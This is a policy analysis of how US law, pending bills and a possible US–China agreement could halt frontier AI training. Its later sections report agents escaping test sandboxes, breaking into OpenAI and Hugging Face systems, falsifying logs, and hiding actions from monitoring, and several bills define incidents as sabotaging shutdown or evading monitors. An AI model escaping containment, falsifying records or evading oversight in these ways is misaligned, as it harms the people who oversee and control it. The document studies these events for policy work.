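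Existing agreements under Section 708 have mostly been about supply. FEMA set one up in 2020 for makers and distributors of medical equipment, and the Energy Department formed a consortium of nuclear fuel companies in 2025. The section's heading mentions "Preparedness Programs and Expansion of Production Capacity and Supply". Someone suing over a slowdown would quote the words about expansion, and the government would rely on "Preparedness Programs". LawAI's lawyers, who suggested using the section for a pause, evidently think the government could win that argument.

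The larger weakness of section 708 is that it can't force developers to join an agreement or stay in one. A developer that refused to join could catch up while the members held back, and a member could leave when a rival's progress alarmed it. The attorney general can also end an agreement at any time, so it would last only as long as the administration supported it. A president could combine section 708 with Title I by inviting the leading developers to agree on a limit and then ordering data centers to apply it to everyone else. The order would look less arbitrary because most of the industry would already have accepted its terms, but it would still need its own legal basis.

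### An act that keeps expiring

Most of the DPA is temporary. Congress has renewed parts of it at least 53 times since 1950, or about once every 17 months. The latest renewals have been much shorter than the five or six years Congress used to grant.

| Expiry date | What happened next |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | Most of the act lapsed until Congress revived it in November |
| 30 January 2026 | Congress extended it in December 2025, in the annual defense bill |
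| 30 September 2026 | Congress extended it in a temporary funding law that Trump signed on 2 September |
| 11 December 2026 | The current deadline |

The last extension, in section 2004 of the funding law (Congressional Record, 2026), is why BIS could still open a compulsory survey in November, after the September deadline had passed. The extension was short because Congress had attached the DPA to the deadline for funding the government. It doesn't reflect strong opposition to the act, since the law passed the Senate by 90 to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

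The allocation power is therefore in force in early December 2026, but it expires within days unless Congress acts again. *Beyond The Midterms* (The Legal 500, 2026) describes another short extension, into January or March 2027, as one likely outcome. The annual defense bill is another possible vehicle for an extension, as it was last year.

Four sections of the act never expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Section 104 bars the government from using the act to control wages or prices without Congress's approval. Section 707 protects companies that obey orders, section 708 covers voluntary agreements, and section 721 lets the president block foreign takeovers. The section that defines "national defense" can expire. If it lapsed with the rest of the act, developers could still make an agreement under section 708, but their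 lawyers would have to argue about what "national defense" meant.

A lapse would be much more serious for a halt based on Title I, since a company could immediately argue that the order against it had no legal basis. The lapse in 2025 lasted about six weeks. An earlier one ran from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that included the Gulf War, and Congress later authorized the act retroactively. Retroactive approval might help the government defend the order in court, but it could not undo a training run that a developer had finished during the lapse.

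This gives opponents of a halt an advantage they wouldn't have against a permanent statute. They could end an order under Title I by stopping a renewal, or by getting a limit on AI orders added to a bill the president would be unwilling to veto, rather than having to pass a bill over a veto.

The DPA Modernization Act of 2026 would temporarily remove this problem by extending the expiring sections to 30 September 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April, but it had no companion bill in the Senate by August. In June, *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Davidson, 2026) proposed adding the text to the House defense bill. Like the bill on CAISI, the DPA bill will expire when this Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it first.

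It would also narrow Title I by letting a president use the priority and allocation powers only to address a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. A president can declare a national emergency alone, as Trump did over energy on his first day back in office, which weakens the restriction. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto the resolution. A halt would need a declaration about AI, which developers could also challenge in court.

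Two smaller changes would help with enforcement. The bill would raise the maximum fine for refusing to answer a section 705 survey from $10,000 to $100,000, which is still trivial for a frontier developer. It would also create a subcommittee on emerging technology to study how fields such as AI and semiconductors affect national defense. Its members could gather evidence for a finding that AI threatened national defense, although the bill mainly asks them to look for ways technology could improve efficiency and fill supply gaps.

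## What new law would add to existing powers

Congress wrote the export-control law and the Defense Production Act for other purposes, so the government would have to interpret them broadly to enforce a halt. Four bills before Congress deal with frontier models directly. All could keep a model off the market in some circumstances, but only the FRONTIER Act would let an official stop training.

### How the four bills work

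The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut their models down. Its sponsors are Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. After a "covered incident", the homeland security secretary, acting through CISA's director, could order a company to cut off users or shut the model down. Officials would then verify the shutdown through an audit, inspection or other technical review. A covered incident occurs when a model sabotages a shutdown instruction, hides its actions or abilities from a monitoring system, or pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage also counts.

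The American AI Security Act would make the June 2 order's voluntary review compulsory and widen it. Its sponsors are Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a model before its first release and before releasing a substantially modified version, according to MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, but could release the model if the government missed its deadline.

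The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 (S. 2938), a bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, would create a testing program in the Energy Department. Developers could not release a model trained with more than 10^26 operations unless they joined the program and gave the department what it requested, including code, training data and weights. The department would also send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days.

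Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, has the most detailed procedure. The commerce secretary could suspend a developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to contribute by helping with a weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading human control.

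The table uses the FRONTIER Act's July text.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | American AI Security Act | FRONTIER Act | Hawley–Blumenthal bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may stop or delay a model | Homeland security secretary | NSA, through its review | Commerce secretary | Nobody, if the developer takes part in testing |
| Trigger | An incident that has already happened outside testing | A planned release or substantial modification | Imminent catastrophic risk | Refusal to take part or hand over material |
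| Models and companies covered | Models that took over $100 million of computing, from companies that offer them to others and earned at least $500 million from them the year before | Covered foundation models, under Commerce Department rules | Models above 10^26 operations, from a company of any size | Models above 10^26 operations, from a company of any size |
| How long it lasts | No time limit | 30 days plus 30, then until the developer carries out the recommendations | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | Until the developer complies; the program ends after seven years |
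| Penalty | Up to $20 million a day for defying an order | No figure reported | Up to $10 million a day; up to 10 years in prison for willful violations | At least $1 million a day |
| Agency that would do the work | CISA | NSA, with the Commerce Department | Commerce Department, with a new under secretary | Energy Department |

### A public model that turns out to be dangerous

Suppose CAISI finds that a model that has been on sale for two months can guide a novice through making a nerve agent, but nobody has yet used it that way.

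Under the Kill Switch Act, the homeland security secretary could act only after an incident. The announcement from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes a power over any system that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the bill's text requires that an incident "has occurred". The bill's list of incidents also covers a model that disobeys its operator more clearly than one that follows a criminal's instructions.

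The act might not cover a new model, even after an incident. It applies only if the company earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year, and a model that went on sale this June earned nothing last year. The department could argue that the phrase covers all of a company's large models together. It could also change the definitions of covered companies and technology, which it would have to update every year, but not the definition of an incident.

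Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA would have had a chance to catch the problem before release. If its testers missed it, MeriTalk's account describes no further review until the developer substantially modified the model. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Energy Department would send the developer a formal report of its test results, but a developer that cooperated could keep selling a model even if it had failed every test.

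The FRONTIER Act fits this case best. The commerce secretary could issue a provisional order at once, without advance notice if the danger were imminent enough. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary would then have 30 days to hold it and decide. A provisional order would lapse after at most 45 days, so if both sides used all their time, the secretary would have five days left to issue a final order. A final order would require a written finding that states its factual basis. It would last 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding based on current facts.

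FRONTIER also weakens the defense Anthropic used in June, that other models could do what Amazon had made Fable 5 do. The bill excludes risks from information already public in a similar form, but only if the source is something "other than a foundation model", so a developer could not use the exclusion by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. The developer could still argue that a rival's help makes the assistance "publicly available" under another clause, though that would defeat the exclusion's apparent purpose. The bill therefore comes close to the capability-based test that a halt would need.

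An order would do little about a model whose weights are already public, because it would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly worked with them, but not someone unconnected to them who runs a downloaded copy.

### A model still in training

Now suppose the developer finds the same ability in a checkpoint of an unreleased model, halfway through training.

The Kill Switch Act would probably not apply, because it covers systems that companies offer to others and excludes activity inside "red-teaming or other structured testing". As Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out, these limits cast doubt on whether the act would have covered the July breach of Hugging Face, which began in an internal OpenAI test of an unreleased model. The American AI Security Act would give the NSA information about training only as release approached,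 so a developer that used its best model internally and never sold it would have nothing to submit.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would give the government more power to get information. It covers a developer as soon as it takes steps to start a training run, and the Energy Department could demand the model's weights during training. Refusing throughout a 100-day run would cost the developer at least $100 million, compared with about $140 million to rent the chips for a run of 10^26 operations. This is a much stronger incentive to comply than the $10,000 fine for ignoring a section 705 survey. But the bill prohibits only release outside the company, so a developer that answered every question could still finish the run and use the model internally.

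Only the FRONTIER Act would let an official stop the training run, but it defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so a company could argue that a model that has used half that amount does not yet qualify. The definition of a frontier developer supports the government's case, because it includes a company that has "initiated the training of" a frontier model. A judge would probably accept an order against a run that was due to pass the threshold, but the sponsors could remove the doubt by adding "or is being trained". Unlike BIS's 2024 proposal, the bill counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total, so a developer couldn't avoid the threshold by splitting training into stages.

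The commerce secretary would also need timely warning of the danger. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed outside verifier and give it access to their records at any time. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the secretary, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A forum analysis, *Congress moves at tech pace*, estimates that about five companies meet the revenue and spending thresholds.

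A well-funded startup with no revenue would have to report safety incidents, but it would not have to register or have a verifier. The secretary could order it to stop training but would have no reliable way to learn that it had started, so BIS would still need its survey.

### From one model to the whole industry

An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act has to name a developer and a model and describe the conduct that creates the danger. To stop five developers for a year, with one model each, the secretary would need a provisional order, a final order and three renewals for every company. That makes 20 written findings, and each company could challenge its own in court. The secretary would also have to lift an order once the developer met the conditions in it. These orders are therefore much better suited to pausing a particular model while its developer fixes it than to banning a class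 of models that nobody has started to build.

The threshold would also become less useful during a long halt. The new under secretary could raise it above 10^26 operations but not lower it. As training methods improved, developers could reach the same capabilities with fewer operations, and the commerce secretary would have no power over models below the threshold. The Kill Switch Act has a similar problem. At $2 an hour for an H100, its $100 million threshold corresponds to about 7 × 10^25 operations, but the same money will buy a larger run as computing gets cheaper. Homeland Security could, however, lower the dollar threshold by rule.

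The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in September 2026, would prohibit the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. The bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research and to keep running when a person tries to shut it down, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The pause would end once the agency existed, so the agency would need its own legal power to continue the pause.

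### What a statute would add

Domestic training is the largest gap in present law. The FRONTIER Act would partly close it, because an order to suspend "development" would bind even a company that exported nothing. The government would no longer need to argue that answering a question is an export or that "allocate" can mean "forbid". The act would also satisfy the major questions doctrine, at least for a model that posed an imminent danger.

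Judges would also have a standard to apply. They could ask whether the evidence supported a finding that a model might contribute to more than 50 deaths, and could set aside a final order as arbitrary. ECRA lets BIS avoid that kind of review. The hearing would answer much of the due process complaint, but a statute could not settle the First Amendment objections, because Congress cannot authorize an unconstitutional restraint on speech.

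The FRONTIER Act's emergency power would have no expiry date, while the DPA's allocation power expires on 11 December unless Congress renews it. Under the FRONTIER Act, however, the commerce secretary "may" issue an order but would not have to, and could end a halt by letting 90 days pass without a new finding. An order under the Kill Switch Act would continue until somebody lifted it, which would make it harder for a reluctant administration to abandon a shutdown quietly.

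The bills do much less to fund enforcement. The Kill Switch Act contains no funding, and Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) notes that the Hawley–Blumenthal bill provides none either. Trahan's summary of the FRONTIER Act mentions no appropriation. Developers would hire the verifiers, but the Commerce Department would have to license them and defend its findings in court. Senate appropriators have proposed about $2.68 billion for CISA in fiscal 2027, or 268 times CAISI's budget. But CISA mostly defends computer networks, and it would need people who can judge whether a model has escaped control.

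FRONTIER would also remove some existing power by making its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could go to court to block a Defense Production Act (DPA) order issued on that ground. The president could still try to use the DPA against a more distant danger, but government lawyers would have to argue that such a danger justified halting an industry.

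### Whether officials would have too much discretion

Writers at the Cato Institute object that any official who can shut down a model may use the power against disfavored companies. Export law already carries that risk, since it let Commerce Secretary Lutnick restrict Anthropic's models in June without giving the company written evidence or a hearing. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary would have to state the conditions for lifting an order, show the developer all the information behind it, and bear the burden of proof at the hearing. Congress would receive a copy of the order within three days. On balance, the bill would leave the secretary with less discretion over dangerous models than export law does now.

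But it has a serious flaw, which is that no court could review a provisional order, except on constitutional grounds, until the secretary issued a final one. A secretary with a grudge could take a product offline for 45 days, two and a half times as long as the June order lasted, and then let the order lapse without having to defend it in court. The secretary could not repeat the order on the same facts, but the first one might put a company out of business. Allowing a judge to review provisional orders within a week would remove most of this danger without slowing the first response.

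A later secretary could also evade the exclusivity clause, because it covers only actions justified by imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary could use export law again by giving the reason in Lutnick's June letter, the danger that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models.

The Kill Switch Act protects companies less. A company would have 48 hours to ask the homeland security secretary to reconsider an order, and if the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could then go to the federal appeals court in Washington. But the act treats the pursuit of an unintended goal as a loss of control, and officials could probably find an example in the logs of any widely used model. The company's main protection would be the requirement that an order be "proportionate".

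Chemical Facility Security News argues that the Hawley–Blumenthal bill's disclosure duty and fines already amount to regulation in practice, and predicts that its testing program would lead to formal regulation. That prediction is plausible because the bill requires a plan for permanent oversight that covers licensing and the monitoring of AI hardware. Congress would still have to pass another law before the Energy Department could license anyone.

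### The bills in December 2026

Neither chamber had passed any of the four bills by early December, and all four will expire when this Congress ends on 3 January. The Kill Switch Act is in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair on 18 November, told Bloomberg Government that Congress could pass it before the new members arrive. The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, is before the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees. Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders in September for a vote on their bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). A draft AI package from the office of Sen. Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, includes an evaluation program with the same name as the one in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill.

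The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, and three of its six original sponsors were Republicans. A dispute has since arisen over how it would affect state laws. The July version would stop states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting rules on AI developers. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would keep stricter state laws in force, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that the full text was still unavailable ten days later.

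Lau and colleagues report that the redraft would also expand incident reporting and require audits of AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Officials could learn about risky training from these audits before a model is released. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. Lieu opposes any bill that would prevent states from going further than federal law, while industry groups want a single national standard. Trahan's version may therefore win over Democrats but lose some of the Republicans she would need to override a veto.

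An override takes two-thirds of the members voting in each chamber. If every seat is filled, everyone votes and all Democrats are in favor, the numbers for the next Congress are:

- **House:** 290 votes needed, minus 259 Democrats, leaves 31 Republicans.
- **Senate:** 67 votes needed, minus 56 Democrats, leaves 11 Republicans.

If every Democrat voted to override a Trump veto, about 18% of House Republicans and a quarter of Senate Republicans would have to join them. Passing the bill in the Senate would usually take only four Republicans. Each Democrat who voted no would raise the number of Republicans needed by one. Republicans who did not want to vote against Trump could also help by staying away. If 16 Republican senators were absent, the 56 Democrats would make up exactly two-thirds of the remaining 84 senators. In the House, 47 Republican absences would be enough.

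Trump has given Republicans little encouragement to support these bills. Solender quotes a September post in which Trump dismissed fears of AI taking over the world and promised that nobody would stop the industry during his term. But Congress has overridden him before, on the must-pass annual defense bill. The Senate completed that override on 1 January 2021 by 81 votes to 13, with many Republicans in favor. The bill included military pay and weapons programs as well as the provisions Trump disliked, and an emergency power over AI would have a better chance in a bill like that than on its own.

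## How much a halt would depend on these institutions

Developers can stop without any new law, as OpenAI did twice in 2026. The federal government could also order a domestic halt, or the United States and China could both agree to stop. The table shows who could meet each of the five needs in each case.

| Need | Companies stop by themselves | Washington orders a stop | The US and China agree to stop |
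|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of who is training what | Each company knows only its own runs | Federal surveys, with help from chip sellers and cloud companies | The same surveys, plus each country's intelligence on the other |
| Judgment of danger | Companies and the evaluators they invite | Private evaluators could run the tests, but a federal official has to adopt the finding | Both governments |
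| Legal power | One company needs none; a joint pause needs antitrust protection | Only federal bodies can order a nationwide stop | Only the federal government can make the agreement and enforce it at home |
| Checking compliance | Outside evaluators, as far as each company lets them in | Private inspectors could help, but companies could refuse them without a federal order | Federal staff would have to host the foreign inspectors |
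| Ability to last | Depends on each company and its rivals | Depends on the president, the courts and Congress | Depends on both governments |

### The company pauses of 2026

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026, several models got around the controls that kept them off the internet while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The model most responsible was an unreleased research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was running with reduced safeguards. Nearly 700 agents took part and falsified logs to hide their actions, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

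On 20 July OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company also suspended research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and gets rewards for success, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*. Some work resumed under tighter controls, and smaller training runs continued.

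In September another research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days, until 1 October. During the pause, the company had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and restarted training.

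Anthropic halted outside hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it announced on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

Federal officials had little visible part in OpenAI's decisions to pause and restart. The company attributed its first pause to the breach and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have critically dangerous hacking abilities, and it mentioned no government order. It also decided for itself when it was safe to restart.

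Outside groups did some checking, but they mostly examined the breach, not the pauses. OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate. OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July in their 91-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). In October the two groups published a separate pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. They found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

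These pauses show that a developer can stop quickly and selectively without a federal agency. OpenAI's engineers knew which workloads were dangerous and could restart them one at a time. A government order would probably be cruder, at least at first.

The pauses were also short, and no rival had to join them. OpenAI has promised to slow or stop developing systems that it can't sufficiently safeguard, but the company decides which systems those are. Its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the models it monitors. A competitor that skips this monitoring can do more research with the same chips. A long voluntary halt would put every participant under the same competitive pressure, and each would want proof that the others had stopped.

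METR or a similar group could supply that proof if all the companies gave it access to their training records. The companies would then need the federal government mainly for the antitrust protection that section 708 gives a joint pause.

### An order from Washington

A domestic order would require much more of federal officials, and their tasks would change as the halt went on.

On the first day of a halt, these institutions would have to choose a legal basis and write an order that an engineer could follow. The order would have to state a limit, say whether the limit includes further training of existing models, and tell developers what to do with runs in progress. The safest instruction is probably to save a checkpoint, stop the run and keep all the records, because deleting a half-trained model would destroy evidence of what it could do. Hospitals and banks would need to know that the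 existing models they use could keep running, and the Pentagon would want to know whether its projects were exempt.

Officials could send a halt order to the leading developers and the largest data-center operators within hours, but confirming that they had obeyed would take longer. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June, anyone could tell because the model stopped responding. A training run has no public users, so outsiders could not tell whether a developer had stopped it.

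In the first month, government lawyers would have to defend the order in court, because a developer could ask a judge within days to suspend it. They would need technical witnesses to explain why training above the limit was dangerous. CAISI's staff are obvious candidates, but the government could also call scientists from universities or from the Energy Department's national laboratories, which run some of the world's largest supercomputers. Meanwhile, BIS would have to send its survey, and someone would have to visit the biggest sites and collect usage records.

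Developers would also ask about borderline cases. A company might want to use an old model to generate training data for a new one, or to train a large model of proteins for drug research. If no official had authority to answer, cautious companies would stop harmless work and others would interpret the order in their own favor.

Over the first year, the main task would be regular inspection. Keeping two inspectors in each of 40 data centers at all times would require 400 inspectors, more than twice the number of special agents BIS has now. One employee covers about 34 of the 168 hours in a week after leave and training, so filling one position around the clock takes five people. At $250,000 each in pay and overhead, the inspectors would cost $100 million a year. That is over 40% of BIS's current budget, but less than the $140 million it would cost to rent chips for a single training run of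 10^26 operations.

Officials would also have to lower the limit during that year as AI training methods improved, so they would have more companies to watch just as the first inspectors finished their training.

State officials and private auditors could do some of this work. California could pass its own limit on training, but a developer could move its runs to data centers in another state. Private auditors could fill many of the inspection jobs, as the FRONTIER Act's sponsors propose for ordinary oversight, but the auditors would still need a federal order to enter a data center without the owner's consent.

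### The dialogue with China

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to talks on AI at the White House in September 2026. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the American statement calls them the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both statements describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits, with the next round due in November, and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents, but neither includes a limit on AI development.

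On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and Chinese governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. Nine days later, Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that their countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a report in Chinese state media.

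It is unclear from public reports whether the dialogue's own November round took place. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department published its rule on rented chips, which China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the chip restrictions among the strains on relations after the summit.

Even the incident channel depends on domestic institutions. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that each government would first need a system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be for one to warn the other. Triolo thought existing AI safety institutes could supply the technical staff. In the United States that would mean CAISI, but no federal law yet requires developers to report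 incidents to it.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may be close to the most that current relations allow. He argues that China is close enough to the American frontier in AI to believe it can catch up, which gives it a reason to keep going. He still sees the talks as a way for both governments to learn about the risks and build some confidence in each other.

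### What an agreement to halt would require

Researchers at MIRI have drafted a treaty that shows how far this dialogue is from a halt to AI development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, to prevent anyone from building AI much smarter than humans until they could do so safely, which the researchers think may take decades.

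The table compares their training limits with the old American reporting threshold. The chip counts assume H100s running at 40% of peak speed for 100 days.

| Operations | Rule | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10^22 | MIRI: report the run in advance and get inspectors' approval | About 3 |
| More than 10^23 | MIRI: no further training of existing models | About 29 |
| More than 10^24 | MIRI: no new training | About 290 |
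| More than 10^26 | Biden's order: report the run to the Commerce Department | About 29,000 |

MIRI's ban would start at a hundredth of the level at which Biden required only a report. It would have outlawed DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about 3 × 10^24 operations. MIRI chose a low limit because nobody can predict a model's capabilities before training it, and because better methods will make models of any given size more capable. It estimates that the compute needed for a given result falls threefold each year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 operations could match today's runs of 10^26 in a little over four years.

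For that reason, they would also ban research that improves frontier training methods. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so governments could check compliance through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers. Neither CAISI nor BIS has experience with anything like this. A research ban would also face the First Amendment problems that Mark and Scher describe.

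The chip rules support the training limits. Each country would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, register it and move it to a declared site that inspectors could visit. A developer that kept exactly 16 H100s outside the system and ran them at 40% of peak speed would need about five years to complete a banned training run of 10^24 operations. The threshold for reporting clusters under Biden's order was about 6,000 times higher.

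This deadline would be very hard to meet in the United States. Sixteen H100s fit in two servers, so the rule would reach universities, hospitals and small companies as well as cloud providers. If BIS had its survey ready, it could have answers from honest companies by about day 72, leaving 48 days to find everyone else and move the chips. The drafters note that the government could use eminent domain, its power to take private property for public purposes with compensation.

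For training runs of 10^22 to 10^24 operations, American and Chinese inspectors would have to be on site and approve the run in writing. Developers would have to show the coalition's technical staff their training code and data, under rules against copying, and provide checkpoints on request. Many American officials would hate having Chinese inspectors in a Texas data center, but China would be just as suspicious of the United States. The drafters expect each side to assume the other is hiding chips.

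The agreement might outlast an American order because neither country could permanently raise the limits without the other's consent. A president could still withdraw from it, as presidents have done with other arms-control treaties.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for this doesn't exist. They propose getting there in stages, starting with transparency and confidence building, and the dialogue could become an early stage if it lasts. They also estimate that if only the United States halted, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. CAISI similarly estimated that DeepSeek trailed the American frontier by eight months. Catching up would bring Chinese developers only to the level where the Americans had stopped, but Congress and the White House would probably start demanding an end to the halt well before then.

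### International inspections that BIS already hosts

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already lets foreign inspectors into private American factories under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention bans the development, production and use of chemical weapons, but many of the chemicals it covers also have ordinary industrial uses. Companies declare certain plants to BIS, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit some of them.

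*15 C.F.R. Part 716* makes the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) the host and escort for inspections. Its staff notify the plant, lead the visit and, when needed, seek an administrative warrant, which a judge can issue without evidence of wrongdoing. At plants that make the most dangerous chemicals, the inspectors check that the company declared its quantities correctly and hasn't diverted anything, according to BIS. On the first visit, the two sides draft an agreement that sets the terms of later inspections at that plant.

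A country that suspects cheating can also ask for a challenge inspection, which may cover a site that had no duty to declare anything. If the owner refuses, the legal requirements are stricter, because the Senate insisted on a criminal search warrant based on probable cause when it approved the convention in 1997.

This work doesn't seem to take many people. The first inspection of an American company was in May 2000, and BIS marked the hundredth in 2008, a rate of about one a month. If each visit occupied five BIS employees for two weeks, including preparation, a year's inspections would take the equivalent of about three full-time staff. Other staff have to process declarations and negotiate with the OPCW. BIS says it completed the first hundred inspections with no reported loss of confidential business information (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2008).

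BIS could reuse much of its chemical inspection process for data centers. Plants must declare when they handle more than a set tonnage of certain chemicals, and data centers could be required to declare when they have more than a set number of chips. The agreements for individual plants would be a good model for rules on which rooms an inspector may enter and which screens must be off. BIS also knows how to prepare companies that are nervous about an inspection. But the law behind these inspections covers only chemicals, so Congress would have to pass a similar one for AI.

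Inspecting computing clusters would be quite different technically from inspecting chemical plants. A chemical plant has tanks and pipes that take time to change, and inspectors can measure stocks or analyze samples. An operator can switch a cluster from serving customers to training a model in minutes, and the training leaves no residue. An annual visit would therefore reveal little about how the cluster was used during the rest of the year. Inspectors would need to be on site all the time, as MIRI's researchers propose for an initial period, or would need equipment that recorded how the chips were used.

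Secrets would also be harder to protect. The weights of a trillion-parameter model can fit on a pocket-sized drive, and a thief who copied them would have the finished model. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors may not take storage devices or data from the site, but American security officials would probably also want to search the inspectors on their way out.

Under its chemical inspection rules, BIS doesn't host inspections at facilities that the Pentagon or the Energy Department owns or leases. If AI rules had a similar exception, the departments that use some of the government's most important clusters would host any inspections there. China would want its inspectors to visit those clusters too, so someone would have to escort them.

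### Building the machinery afterwards

Some people might argue that these details matter little, because a government frightened enough to halt AI development would not leave the job to a center with $10 million a year. It could move staff from the NSA and the national laboratories, ask Congress for billions of dollars, and hire engineers who had lost their jobs because of the halt. Those engineers would know where a developer might hide a training run, but some might be reluctant to offend companies they hoped to work for again.

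History gives this argument some support. The table shows how long four federal bodies or programs took to start working.

| Body or program | Time to start working | What it inherited |
|---|---|---|
| War Production Board, 1942 | 25 days to the end of civilian car production; about 17 months to a full system for allocating steel, copper and aluminum | Staff and plans from earlier defense agencies |
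| Atomic Energy Commission, 1946 | Five months from the signing of its statute to control of the nuclear program | The Manhattan Project's laboratories, factories and workers |
| Transportation Security Administration, 2001 | One year to put federal screeners in the country's commercial airports | Existing checkpoints and a well-understood task |
| Industry inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | 37 months to the first inspection of an American company | A detailed treaty, but no domestic law or rules |

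The War Production Board is the most relevant case for the first day of a halt. President Roosevelt created it on 16 January 1942, and the last civilian car left the assembly line on 10 February. The car industry had few companies and enormous factories, much as frontier AI does now, and the board's predecessors had been cutting car production since the previous year. The board needed far longer to allocate scarce metals among thousands of manufacturers, because it had to find out what each used and needed. An AI halt would probably follow the same pattern, stopping the leading developers quickly and bringing everyone else under control slowly.

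The Atomic Energy Commission took over about 38,000 contract workers and many operating sites on 1 January 1947. It could start quickly because the Army had already spent more than four years building the program. A government halting AI would start with much less. Its closest equivalents are CAISI, BIS's survey office and the chemical inspection program, which are all small.

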